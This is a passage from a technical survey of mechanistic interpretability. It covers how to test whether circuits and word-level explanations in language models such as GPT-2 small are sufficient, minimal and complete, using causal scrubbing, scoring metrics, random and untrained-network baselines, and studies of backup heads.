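| Zeros | −27% |
| Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other correct letter | +1% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% |

The neurons do nearly the same thing on every question. Their typical activation had a size of 2.53 and differed from its average over the other questions by only 0.12. Replacing their values with those from a question about another country, or from a question with the other correct letter, therefore didn't disturb the answer, as it should have if the neurons had carried information about Paris or the correct letter. Zeroing them removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, but this signal cannot explain why the model chooses Paris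 over Stockholm.

The way Yavuz selected the neurons probably contributed to this. Yavuz ranked them using an estimate that multiplies each neuron's activation by its influence on the margin, which favours neurons that are always strongly active. A ranking based on the *difference* between two questions would have given these neurons low scores. The replacement value therefore affects which components a search finds as well as how well they score.

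Replacing components with their values from other inputs of the same kind is a *content-matched control*, which Yavuz recommends in addition to random neurons. The control can tell groups apart, since values from other questions did disrupt the answer in Yavuz's second study, on questions that require two facts. A null result is limited evidence, because the 12 neurons might still carry something that all the questions share, such as the fact that the answer should be a letter. The study also involved only one small model and twenty questions, and it tested removal, not sufficiency. It still shows that a group can beat random neurons and transfer to new questions without any sign of question-specific content.

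### Causal scrubbing

The content-matched control tests one simple hypothesis, that a group carries nothing that differs between questions. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* extends the idea to detailed hypotheses about what each component does. Any such hypothesis implies that some activations are interchangeable, so the method interchanges them and checks whether the behaviour survives:

1. State which components matter and which feature of the input each one represents.
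2. Replace each of these components' activations with its value on a random input that has the same feature.
3. Replace all other components' activations with values from any random input.
4. Compare the model's average loss with its original loss.

Miller and colleagues give the example of a component that supposedly detects whether a number is even. If it does, the component's activation on 8 should work just as well when the input is 4. For IOI, suppose the hypothesis is that a head represents only whether the first or the second name is repeated. We could replace its activation with the one from "When Anna and Tom went for a walk, Tom gave an apple to", where the second name is also the repeated one. If the model still answers "Mary", the result is consistent with the hypothesis. If the head instead represents the name "John", the replacement activation represents "Tom", and the preference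 for "Mary" over "John" should weaken.

An ordinary sufficiency test leaves the activations inside the circuit unchanged, so it cannot test what they represent. Causal scrubbing can, so it comes closer to measuring faithfulness. It also takes much more computation, because the full method treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Passing the test is also weak evidence if the hypothesis is vague. If the hypothesis says that each component represents everything about the input, the only permitted replacement is the original activation, and the test always succeeds.

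More specific hypotheses can also pass when they are wrong. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on artificial examples with known answers. Correct hypotheses usually passed, but so did some false ones, when increases and decreases in loss cancelled out across prompts. If the loss is 1.0 on each of two prompts and scrubbing changes it to 0.5 and 1.5, the average is still 1.0. Comparing the outputs prompt by prompt would reveal the change.

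### Missing words and unfamiliar prompts

Explanations made of input tokens raise the same problem, because the other words must be deleted, masked or replaced. Deleting them adds no information, but it shifts the remaining words and can change the question. Without "Mary and", the IOI prompt becomes "When John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", which is fluent but no longer has two candidates. Masking keeps the remaining words in place but fills the gaps with a marker or an average vector, which may be as unfamiliar to the model as zeros are to a head. Replacing the words can keep the prompt natural, but like resampling it introduces new evidence. Replacing "Mary" with "Anna", for example, makes "Anna" a reasonable answer.

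A common objection is that altered prompts are unlike anything in the model's training data. When masking changes the answer, the cause may be the missing words or the unfamiliar masked prompt. This problem is particularly serious in searches for small sufficient sets, because keeping 5 words out of 100 means replacing the other 95 with masks.

One reply is to train the model on prompts with parts masked. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this with Steerling-8B, a model that learns by filling in masked tokens. The share of masked tokens during training ranges from none to all of them, so the model learns to treat a mask as "no information at this position". Its prediction from a partly masked text should then approximate an average over the plausible ways to fill the gaps, which is close to what we need to judge whether the visible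 words are enough. Some masked prompts can still be unfamiliar to the model, because training masks are random, while a search looks for unusual combinations of words that preserve the output.

If a model was not trained with masks, a researcher can still test how it reacts to them by taking prompts with a lot of irrelevant text, masking as many of the irrelevant words as the explanation leaves out, and measuring how often the answer changes. If the answer rarely changes, the masks themselves are probably not the problem. If it often changes, a failed sufficiency test is only weak evidence that the missing words mattered, and the search may have kept some words only because they offset the effect of the masks.

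## Scoring sufficiency and comparing with random sets

Once the replacement values are chosen, an experimenter can run the kept set on every test prompt and compare its output with the full model's. To combine these comparisons into one sufficiency score, the experimenter must decide which errors count and whether they can cancel out. We can't tell whether a score of, say, 87% is good until we know how random sets of the same size score.

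### Scores for circuits

Call the full model M and the circuit C, and let x₁ to xₙ be the test prompts. The *unchanged-answer rate* is the share of prompts on which both give the same answer:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer}_C(x_i) = \text{answer}_M(x_i)\big],$$

where **1**[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This rate ignores confidence. A circuit that prefers "Mary" by 0.1 logits counts as matching a model that prefers her by 3.56.

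*Logit difference recovered*, the score behind the IOI circuit's 87%, does reflect confidence. If d is the logit difference, the score is

$$100\% \times \frac{\sum_i d_C(x_i)}{\sum_i d_M(x_i)}.$$

*KL divergence*, which ACDC uses, compares the probability p of every token t in the vocabulary:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} p_M(t\mid x_i)\,\ln\frac{p_M(t\mid x_i)}{p_C(t\mid x_i)}.$$

The divergence is zero only if all the probabilities match on every prompt, so it is the strictest of these scores. But it also counts differences unrelated to the task. GPT-2 small gives the correct name only 49% of the probability on average, so a circuit could choose between the two names exactly as the model does and still diverge a lot because it assigns different probabilities to words such as "the".

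In the following example, the model prefers the right name by 2 logits on each of four prompts. The circuit is far too confident on two of them and wrong on the other two. (The last column assumes that the two names share all the probability.)

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered | Circuit's answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 250% | right | 0.24 |
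| 2 | 2 | 5 | 250% | right | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −50% | wrong | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | −50% | wrong | 0.83 |
| Overall | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% right | 0.53 |

The circuit recovers exactly 100% of the logit difference, whether we divide the averages or average the percentages, yet it gets half the answers wrong. Errors can't cancel out this way in KL divergence because it is never negative. They also show up in the average absolute gap between the two logit differences, which is 3 here.

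Miller and colleagues found something similar with the IOI circuit when they calculated the percentage for each prompt separately. The middle half of the scores could span as much as 50 percentage points, and the circuit did consistently better on prompts that name the subject first. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model barely favoured either name. If the model gives the right name a lead of 0.01 and the circuit gives it a lead of 2, the score is 20,000%. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

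### Scores above 100% and arbitrary thresholds

*MIB* measures how far a circuit gets from the empty circuit ∅, in which every component is ablated, to the full model:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where m is the logit difference. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means that it equals the model. This can differ a lot from the logit difference recovered. Suppose the replacement values come from prompts with the opposite answer, so that the full model has a logit difference of 3 and the empty circuit has −3. A circuit with a logit difference of 1.8 then recovers 60% by the earlier formula, but its f is 4.8/6, or 80%.

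Both scores can exceed 100%, because a circuit that omits opposing components can overshoot the model's preference. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a score of 3.48 for one type of temporarily ambiguous sentence in Pythia-70m, a small language model. This is much worse than a score of 0.9, because the circuit's preference is far from the model's. Other circuits in the study scored as low as 0.07. Lowering the threshold for including a component moved the scores towards 1, but slowly and unsteadily.

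Researchers often ignore overshooting when they decide which circuits to accept. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the usual procedure is to take the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target score, generally at least 80%, on held-out prompts. This rule would accept both the circuit that scored 3.48 and the circuit in the four-prompt example. An acceptance range such as 0.9 to 1.1, combined with a limit on the errors for single prompts, would reject both.

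The 80% threshold has no theoretical basis. The IOI circuit passes at 80% and fails at 90%, though GPT-2 small is the same model in both cases. If a researcher uses the score on the held-out prompts to choose the circuit's size, those prompts become tuning data, so the final score has to be measured on new prompts.

### A curve instead of one point

Suppose that two search methods each produce circuits of several sizes. With 1% of the edges, the first method's circuit scores 0.78 and the second's scores 0.10. With 5% of the edges, both score 0.82. If we report only the smallest circuit that scores at least 0.8, the result is the same for both methods, a circuit with 5% of the edges. We need the scores at several sizes to see that the first method's 1% circuit scores almost as high, which makes it a better choice for anyone who wants a small explanation.

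*MIB* therefore computes f for circuits with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. If C_k is the circuit with a proportion k of the edges,

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best. If a method's circuits score 0.5 at half the sizes and 1.5 at the other half, its CPR is 1, the same as if they scored 1 at every size. Its CMD is 0.5, because CMD uses the absolute difference from 1, so scores above and below 1 don't cancel.

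*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the components that make a model good at a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including its mistakes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods that correctly identify strong opposing components, because including those components in small circuits lowers f and raises CMD. The objection is fair if the aim is to rank components by importance. But a small circuit in which the opposing components outweigh the helpful ones does not reproduce the model's behaviour, so it should count as a failure of sufficiency, as it does under CMD. Recent work, including *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), still uses CMD.

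A bigger drawback is that both integrals give most of their weight to circuits that nobody would study. Half of the weight goes to circuits with more than half of the model's edges. If a method's circuits scored 0 at every size up to 2% and 1 from 5% upwards, its CMD would be only 0.035. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 650 edges, already more than anyone can examine closely. A low CMD is therefore weak evidence that a small circuit is sufficient, and it is better to publish the curve itself, on an axis that spreads out the small sizes.

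### Scores for input tokens

For explanations made of words, the best-known scores come from the benchmark that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built from seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class on the text x, let r be the words in the explanation, and let x∖r be the text without them. Then

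$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x\setminus r).$$

Suppose a model gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.8 when the input is only the explanation, and to 0.3 when the input is everything else. Sufficiency is the first drop, 0.1, and comprehensiveness is the second, 0.6. Despite the name, *lower* sufficiency is better, because it means the model lost less confidence. Comprehensiveness measures how necessary the explanation is, not how complete it is, so an explanation can score near zero because the rest of the text is enough to produce the same prediction.

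Longer explanations tend to do better on both scores, since one that includes the whole text has a perfect sufficiency of 0. For methods that rank words instead of selecting them, DeYoung and colleagues therefore average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a model's builder can improve these scores without improving the explanations. Both scores depend on how the model treats texts with most of their words missing, or with only the key words missing. Such texts look different from ordinary ones, so another program can recognise them. Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper around an existing model:

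1. For every training text, make two more versions, one with only the explanation and one with the explanation removed.
2. Train a classifier to recognise which kind of text it has received and, for the two altered kinds, which class the model had predicted.
3. If the text is an ordinary one, pass it to the original model and return that model's output.
4. If the text contains only the explanation for a class, return that class with a probability of 1.
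5. If the text lacks the explanation for a class, return a probability of 0 for that class.

They used several methods to select the top 10% of words as the explanation, including the model's attention weights and LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions on altered copies of the text. The table gives some results for film reviews and for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages (BoolQ), with sufficiency converted to ERASER's sign convention.

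| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, film reviews | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| LIME, film reviews | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients, BoolQ | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → −0.25 |
| LIME, BoolQ | 0.09 → 0.73 | −0.08 → −0.26 |

The accuracy on ordinary texts did not change, and the explanations of those texts stayed essentially the same. Comprehensiveness improved more because it had more room to do so. On the film reviews, the original model still had 77.7% confidence in its prediction after the explanation was gone, while its confidence from the explanation alone was already 85.8%. With the wrapper, even randomly chosen words got better combined scores than any of the real methods did without it. (The published table has identical figures for random words on both datasets, probably through a copying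 error, so the size of this last effect is uncertain.)

The wrapper result shows that two models can give the same output on every real text, with the same explanations, and still get completely different scores, so comparing the scores of different models is risky. Comparing two explanations of the *same* model is safer, because how the model responds to mutilated text affects both, though not necessarily to the same extent. Nobody suspects ordinary models of containing such a wrapper, so the result does not show that published scores are fraudulent.

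### Random sets as a baseline

DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings of the words, averaged over ten runs. These are their sufficiency figures for three of the datasets, including FEVER, in which the model has to decide whether a text supports a claim:

| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
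| BoolQ | 0.022 | 0.031 | −0.154 | 0.005 |

The last column shows that attention clearly finds words that matter more than random ones on the film reviews, but not on BoolQ. With the words attention selects, the model loses less confidence on BoolQ (only 0.022) than on the film reviews, but on BoolQ it loses even less with random words. The loss is small there because the model's confidence hardly depends on which words it sees.

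Circuits need the same comparison, and the random sets should match the candidate in size. *MIB* gives every edge a random importance between −1 and 1, builds circuits from the edges with the highest values, and averages over three draws. On its tasks, the random circuits have a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75. A method would get exactly 0.75 if its circuits recovered none of the model's behaviour with up to half of the edges, and all of it only with every edge. So random circuits are nearly useless even when they contain half of the edges.

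This makes random edges an easy baseline to beat. If we pick 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges at random, they will almost always score the same as the empty circuit, because they won't form an unbroken path from the input to the output. A more demanding baseline uses random sets that are connected and have the same number of components in each layer as the candidate. Random groups of neurons should also be about as active as the candidate group. Even then, the content-matched control may reveal a problem that the comparison with random neurons doesn't, as it did for the neurons that Yavuz tested on capital cities.

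### Five hypothesis tests on published circuits

Shi and colleagues turned such comparisons into formal tests. Each test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a statement that the researcher assumes to be true. The researcher rejects it if data at least as extreme as those observed would occur less than 5% of the time under that assumption.

| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if the test |
|---|---|---|
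| Equivalence | the circuit outperforms the model on 40% to 60% of prompts | does not reject it |
| Independence | the model's scores without the circuit are unrelated to its normal scores | does not reject it |
| Minimality | removing a given edge has more effect than over 90% of removals of random extra edges | does not reject it for any edge |
| Sufficiency | the circuit is closer to the model than fewer than 90% of random circuits are | rejects it |
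| Partial necessity | removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | rejects it |

They ran the tests on six circuits. Two are in tiny compiled transformers, the one that outputs the share of characters that are "x" and another that reverses a sequence. The third, in a two-layer model, performs *induction*, or continuing a repeated sequence. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The last two are GPT-2 small's circuits for IOI and for completing a year.

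| Test | Share of "x" | Reversal | Induction | IOI | Year | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | disputed |
| Sufficiency: beats random circuits with this share of the edges | – | – | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Partial necessity, against circuits from the rest of the model | – | – | pass | pass | pass | pass |
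| Partial necessity, against circuits from the whole model | – | – | pass | pass | pass | fail |

**Equivalence.** If a circuit really behaves like the model, each should outperform the other about equally often. Writing s for the task score, the null hypothesis is

$$\left|\,P\big(s(C(x)) > s(M(x))\big) - \tfrac12\,\right| < 0.1.$$

The IOI circuit outperformed the model on 24% of prompts, the docstring circuit on 10%, the year circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%, so all four failed. The compiled circuits match their models exactly, so neither ever outperforms the other and the test cannot be run. Shi and colleagues count these circuits as passing.

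Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not prove equivalence, because a small sample may contain too little evidence to detect a difference. If a circuit outperforms the model on 5 of 20 prompts, the p-value is 0.13 and the circuit passes. If it outperforms the model on the same share of a larger sample, 25 of 100 prompts, the p-value is about 0.001 and it fails. A researcher could therefore make a poor circuit pass by testing fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real difference.

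The remedy is to make the null hypothesis that the share lies *outside* 40% to 60%, so that the circuit passes only if the data rule this out. Even a circuit that outperformed the model on exactly half of the prompts would then need almost 80 prompts to pass. But the size of the errors would still not affect the result. The circuit in the four-prompt example outperforms the model on two prompts and underperforms on two, so with enough prompts of the same kind it would also pass this test, despite getting half the answers wrong.

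**Independence.** If the circuit performs all the computation for a task, the scores of the rest of the model should not be associated with the intact model's scores across prompts. Shi and colleagues test this by removing the circuit, scoring what remains on each prompt, and measuring the association between the two sets of scores with a statistic that also detects nonlinear relationships. They then shuffle the pairs many times to see how strong an association arises by chance.

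The p-value was 0.669 for induction, 0.01 for IOI and docstring, and below 0.001 for the year circuit. To three decimals, the association was the same (0.001) for induction, IOI and docstring, so the verdicts do not depend only on its strength. The induction dataset also has only 40 text sequences, which makes a weak association easy to miss. A circuit can also fail the test without lacking an important part. Prompts with common names might be slightly easier both for the intact model and for what is left of it, and that alone could produce an association.

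**Minimality.** Removing any edge changes the score at least a little, so the test needs to know how much change an irrelevant edge causes. Shi and colleagues obtain this from *inflated circuits*:

1. Add a random path from the input to the output, with at least one edge that the circuit lacks.
2. Remove one of the new edges and record the average absolute change in the task score.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times for IOI and the year task, and 1,000 times for the other circuits.
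4. Remove each original edge in turn, and compare its effect with the recorded ones.

The test divides the 5% significance level by the number of edges it examines. This *Bonferroni correction* keeps the chance of wrongly calling any edge superfluous below 5%, but also makes it easier for a large circuit to pass.

The year circuit clearly failed, and Shi and colleagues could remove about half of its edges without making it less like the model. They report in the main text that the docstring circuit passes, but in the appendix that fewer than half of its edges have a significantly greater effect than the random ones, so the result is best treated as unsettled. The random extra edges in the docstring model had almost no effect, so an edge can have a greater effect than they do and still contribute very little. A small group of edges could be removed without affecting the circuit's score.

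The first three tests are so strict that a useful circuit may well fail them. The sufficiency test only requires the circuit to resemble the model more than random circuits do. For each comparison, Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits by adding random paths until each had the required number of edges. The candidate passes if it beats at least 96 of them, because a circuit that beats 90% of all random circuits would beat 96 or more in a sample of 100 only about 2% of the time.

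The IOI and year circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if each edge is kept with 90% probability, the chance of keeping every edge in a particular 68-edge circuit is 0.9⁶⁸, or less than one in a thousand. Nearly every random circuit therefore lacks something important, even at this size. The test shows that the candidate is not an arbitrary collection of edges, although a circuit with a few missing or superfluous parts could pass just as easily.

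The **partial necessity** test also uses 100 random circuits, but it removes the circuits instead of keeping them. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include the discovered circuit's own edges, this no longer held for the docstring circuit.

Shi and colleagues then made the random circuits larger and found that, for IOI and the year task, removing the candidate did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when the replacement values came from altered prompts, but not when they were zeros. The opposing heads probably explain this. When all the IOI components take their values from a prompt with other names, the output has no preference between "Mary" and "John", but when only the circuit does, the opposing heads outside it may still push against "Mary",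 which takes the output further from the intact model's. Damage from removal therefore does not reliably measure how much of the mechanism a circuit contains.

### Untrained networks

A random set is a single draw, while a circuit is the best result of a search that may have tried thousands of sets. Beating random sets may therefore show only that searching works better than not searching. For a fairer comparison, the search itself should run on a network that has no mechanism to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a general procedure:

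1. Replace the network's weights with random ones, keeping the architecture.
2. Run the complete method on this network and score the explanation it finds.
3. Repeat with B different sets of random weights.
4. Count how many of these scores are at least as good as the score on the trained network, and calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

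Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if the trained network beats them all. With 100, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099.

The paper tried this on *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks. The other layers still contain this information, but much of it is already present in the word vectors, and random layers pass it on.

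The paper did not run this test on circuits. An untrained GPT-2 small would have almost no preference between "Mary" and "John", so calculating the percentage of the logit difference that a circuit recovers would involve dividing by nearly zero. With KL divergence, even the empty circuit scores very well if the corrupted prompt hardly changes the network's output, because its divergence is tiny. A better measure would be the share of the empty circuit's divergence that the found circuit removes.

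Less drastic controls test narrower claims. Researchers can randomise a few layers, shuffle the correct answers, or use a checkpoint from early in training. Several of these controls need at most one forward run, so the compute required is rarely a good reason to omit them. For a circuit search, however, each control also requires running the search again.

### Controlling errors when selecting edges

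These tests are applied to a finished circuit. In 2026, *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* proposed limiting false discoveries earlier, while the search selects edges. The method estimates each edge's marginal contribution to the task and applies one threshold to the whole network, combined with a statistical threshold that controls the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of including even one edge that does not belong.

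Such control is difficult in a large network. With a Bonferroni correction for 32,491 edges, each edge needs a p-value below 0.0000015. By the formula for random networks, reaching that threshold would take about 650,000 random networks, so a practical method has to make further assumptions about how the effects of irrelevant edges vary. It also needs a definition of "irrelevant". Almost every edge in a trained network has some tiny effect, and with enough prompts nearly all of these effects would differ significantly from zero. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each edge with randomly added ones.

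Another option is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of selected items that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this to features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into many rarely active parts. Each feature gets a *knockoff*, an artificial copy with the same correlations to the other features but no link of its own to the correct label. A classifier then receives both, and the real feature counts as a discovery only if its weight exceeds its copy's by a large enough margin.

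Enkhbayar examined the 512 most active features at one layer of Pythia-70M on 4,096 film-review sentences and selected 129 as related to sentiment, with a target rate of 10%. If the assumptions hold, about 13 of the 129 or fewer would be false on average. But the artificial copies rely on the features roughly following a normal distribution, which is doubtful for features that are usually zero. Enkhbayar also calls the other 75% of the features noise, which does not follow, since a test can miss a real association. And the method tests whether a feature is associated with sentiment, not whether the model uses it. Selecting edges in the same way would require artificial edges that behave like real ones but play no part in the task. The random paths in inflated circuits are the closest so far.

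## Testing whether every member of the set is needed

A circuit with a high sufficiency score may contain heads that do nothing, and it may lack heads that the model uses. Researchers look for both faults by removing parts of the circuit. Removing one component at a time, as in Shi and colleagues' minimality test, can mislead because another component may compensate for its removal. More thorough tests also remove groups of components.

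### Minimality and completeness of the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues designed two such tests for their 26-head circuit. Write F(C) for the average logit difference when only the heads in circuit C are intact, M for the full model, and C∖K for the circuit without a group of heads K. The circuit is minimal in their sense if, for every head v in it, there is some group K of its other heads that makes this change large:

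$$\big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big|.$$

It is complete if the following gap is small for *every* group K of its heads:

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|.$$

The minimality test compares two incomplete versions of the circuit, one with a given head and one without it. For example, four heads steer attention away from the repeated name "John". With all four removed, the circuit's logit difference is 0.24. Restoring any one of them raises it to between 0.43 and 1.01, so each of the four makes a difference when the other three are missing.

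All 26 heads passed, but the test is lenient because the experimenter may choose the most favourable K for each head. Two backup heads changed the logit difference only from 0.41 to 0.45. One name mover passed even though removing it, after the other two were gone, raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

Hadad and colleagues' four kinds of minimality do not include this one. In the model with two parallel routes, the circuit {A1, A2, B1, B2} passes this test because A1 matters once B1 and B2 are removed. But the circuit isn't even quasi-minimal, because it still produces the answer after losing any single member. The test is deliberately lenient, since a stricter one would reject any circuit that includes its own backups.

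The completeness test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compares what is left. If the circuit is only {A1, A2} and we remove A1, the circuit fails while the model still answers by the other route. Because trying all 67 million subsets of the 26 heads is impractical, Wang and colleagues tried three shortcuts:

- ten random subsets;
- each functional group of heads, such as all the name movers;
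- a greedy search, which repeatedly drew ten of the remaining heads at random and removed the one with the largest effect.

The random subsets and functional groups produced only small gaps. The greedy search produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference (the circuit's sufficiency score is also 87%, but this is a coincidence). One of the sets it found combined two name movers, two induction heads and a head that attends to the previous token. Because the sets mixed heads with different functions, Wang and colleagues could not tell what the circuit was missing.

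The cruder circuit without backups had the better sufficiency score, but it failed the completeness test even when random subsets or functional groups were removed. The test therefore detected a fault that the sufficiency score missed. However, both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search, so a good result on a few random subsets is weak evidence of completeness.

Many later studies use a simpler measure. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) calls a circuit complete if ablating it hurts performance as much as ablating every component under study. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that accuracy fell to zero in 69 of 75 such ablations. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), removing the IOI circuit lowered median accuracy from 0.99 to 0.52, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing, while removing random edges left it at 0.98.

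This measure requires only one removal, but it tests whether the circuit is necessary. A pass shows that removing the circuit interrupts every route, but the circuit may contain only one component from each. In the two-route model, the pair A1 and B1 would pass despite lacking half of the mechanism.

### Backups and self-repair

The name mover heads are the best-studied case of parts that look unnecessary because others compensate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three main name movers, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their original outputs, so that the backups could not compensate, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of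 their separate effects.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) relates such cases to two problems in the philosophy of causation. In *overdetermination*, several causes are active and each is enough alone to produce the effect. In *preemption*, one cause produces the effect, but another would have produced it if the first had been absent. Removing one cause changes little in either case, but only preemption involves a backup cause that was inactive before the removal.

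Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small learned its backups from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found attention layers compensating for one another in models trained without it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect in models of several sizes and families, using a million tokens of ordinary text. The repair was imperfect and usually left a small but noticeable loss. Removing a single head therefore tends to understate its importance but does not hide it completely.

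*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair in IOI to the two heads that lower the correct name's logit, rather than to backups. These heads attend less to the name once the name movers are removed, so they lower its logit less.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that all self-repair works by releasing opposition that was already there. They gradually weakened the signal in one or two key neurons while four models judged statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 52 supported the answer more as the signal weakened, and the change was close to a straight line. If a backup had switched on at some point, the line should have bent there. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern.

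The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on these tasks, but weaker evidence that every compensating head opposes the answer before the damage. Ahmad and colleagues use "counterweight" for any component whose support rises as the signal falls, which would include a backup that takes over gradually. But if they are right that the compensating components are already active in the intact model, a circuit that omits them misdescribes how the model normally works as well as how it responds to damage.

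Finding a backup requires testing the effect of its removal after the main components have been removed. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by any score that examines components separately in the intact model. Their method compares the effect of removing each head before and after removing the main heads, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a randomly chosen IOI backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

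They then repeated the completeness test for one K, the three main name movers. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.30 for the original circuit. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads to the circuit without backups reduced its gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave a gap of 0.50. Heads chosen by a simpler ranking reduced the gap further, to 0.18, but removing them had effects much less like those of removing the known backups. So a small gap for one removal doesn't show that a circuit contains the right heads.

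Another check is to remove the circuit and search for a new one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models with EAP-IG, and the new circuits recovered almost none of the behaviour. This is evidence against a compact backup circuit that works independently, although removing the original circuit may have cut connections that a backup would need.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

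In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain which components a search misses by treating circuits as combinations of three gates. An AND gate requires all its inputs, an OR gate requires at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. The result depends on whether the experiment uses *noising*, which starts from the ordinary prompt and replaces activations with corrupted ones, or *denoising*, which starts from the corrupted prompt and restores the ordinary activations.

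Suppose heads P and Q feed a component R, and each head outputs 1 on the ordinary prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. An OR gate computes

$$R = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - P - Q).$$

On the ordinary prompt, P = Q = 1 and R = 1. Corrupting either P or Q alone gives R = 1 − ReLU(0) = 1, so noising each head separately makes both look useless. If a deletion search corrupts P first and leaves it corrupted, then corrupting Q as well gives R = 1 − ReLU(1) = 0, so the search keeps Q. If it corrupts Q first, it keeps P. A gradient method such as EAP misses both heads because R is flat around P + Q = 2.

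Denoising starts from P = Q = 0, where R = 0. Restoring either head raises R to 1, so it finds both. For an AND gate the results are reversed:

| Gate | Noising, each input separately | Noising, greedy search | Denoising, each input separately | Denoising, greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | both | both | neither | one |
| OR | neither | one | both | both |
| ADDER | both | both | both | both |

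Chen and colleagues ran both noising and denoising searches on GPT-2 small. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. On IOI, removing one edge from an AND gate changed the output about as much as removing two, while removing one edge from an OR gate changed little. The OR result partly follows from the labelling, since noising would have found an edge with a large effect of its own. The labels are also reliable only if the two searches return circuits of similar size. If one circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER edges that the other lacks, and these will be mislabelled as AND or OR.

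The gates seem to match known functions in the IOI circuit. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one head that suppresses attention to "John", while AND gates joined heads with different roles.

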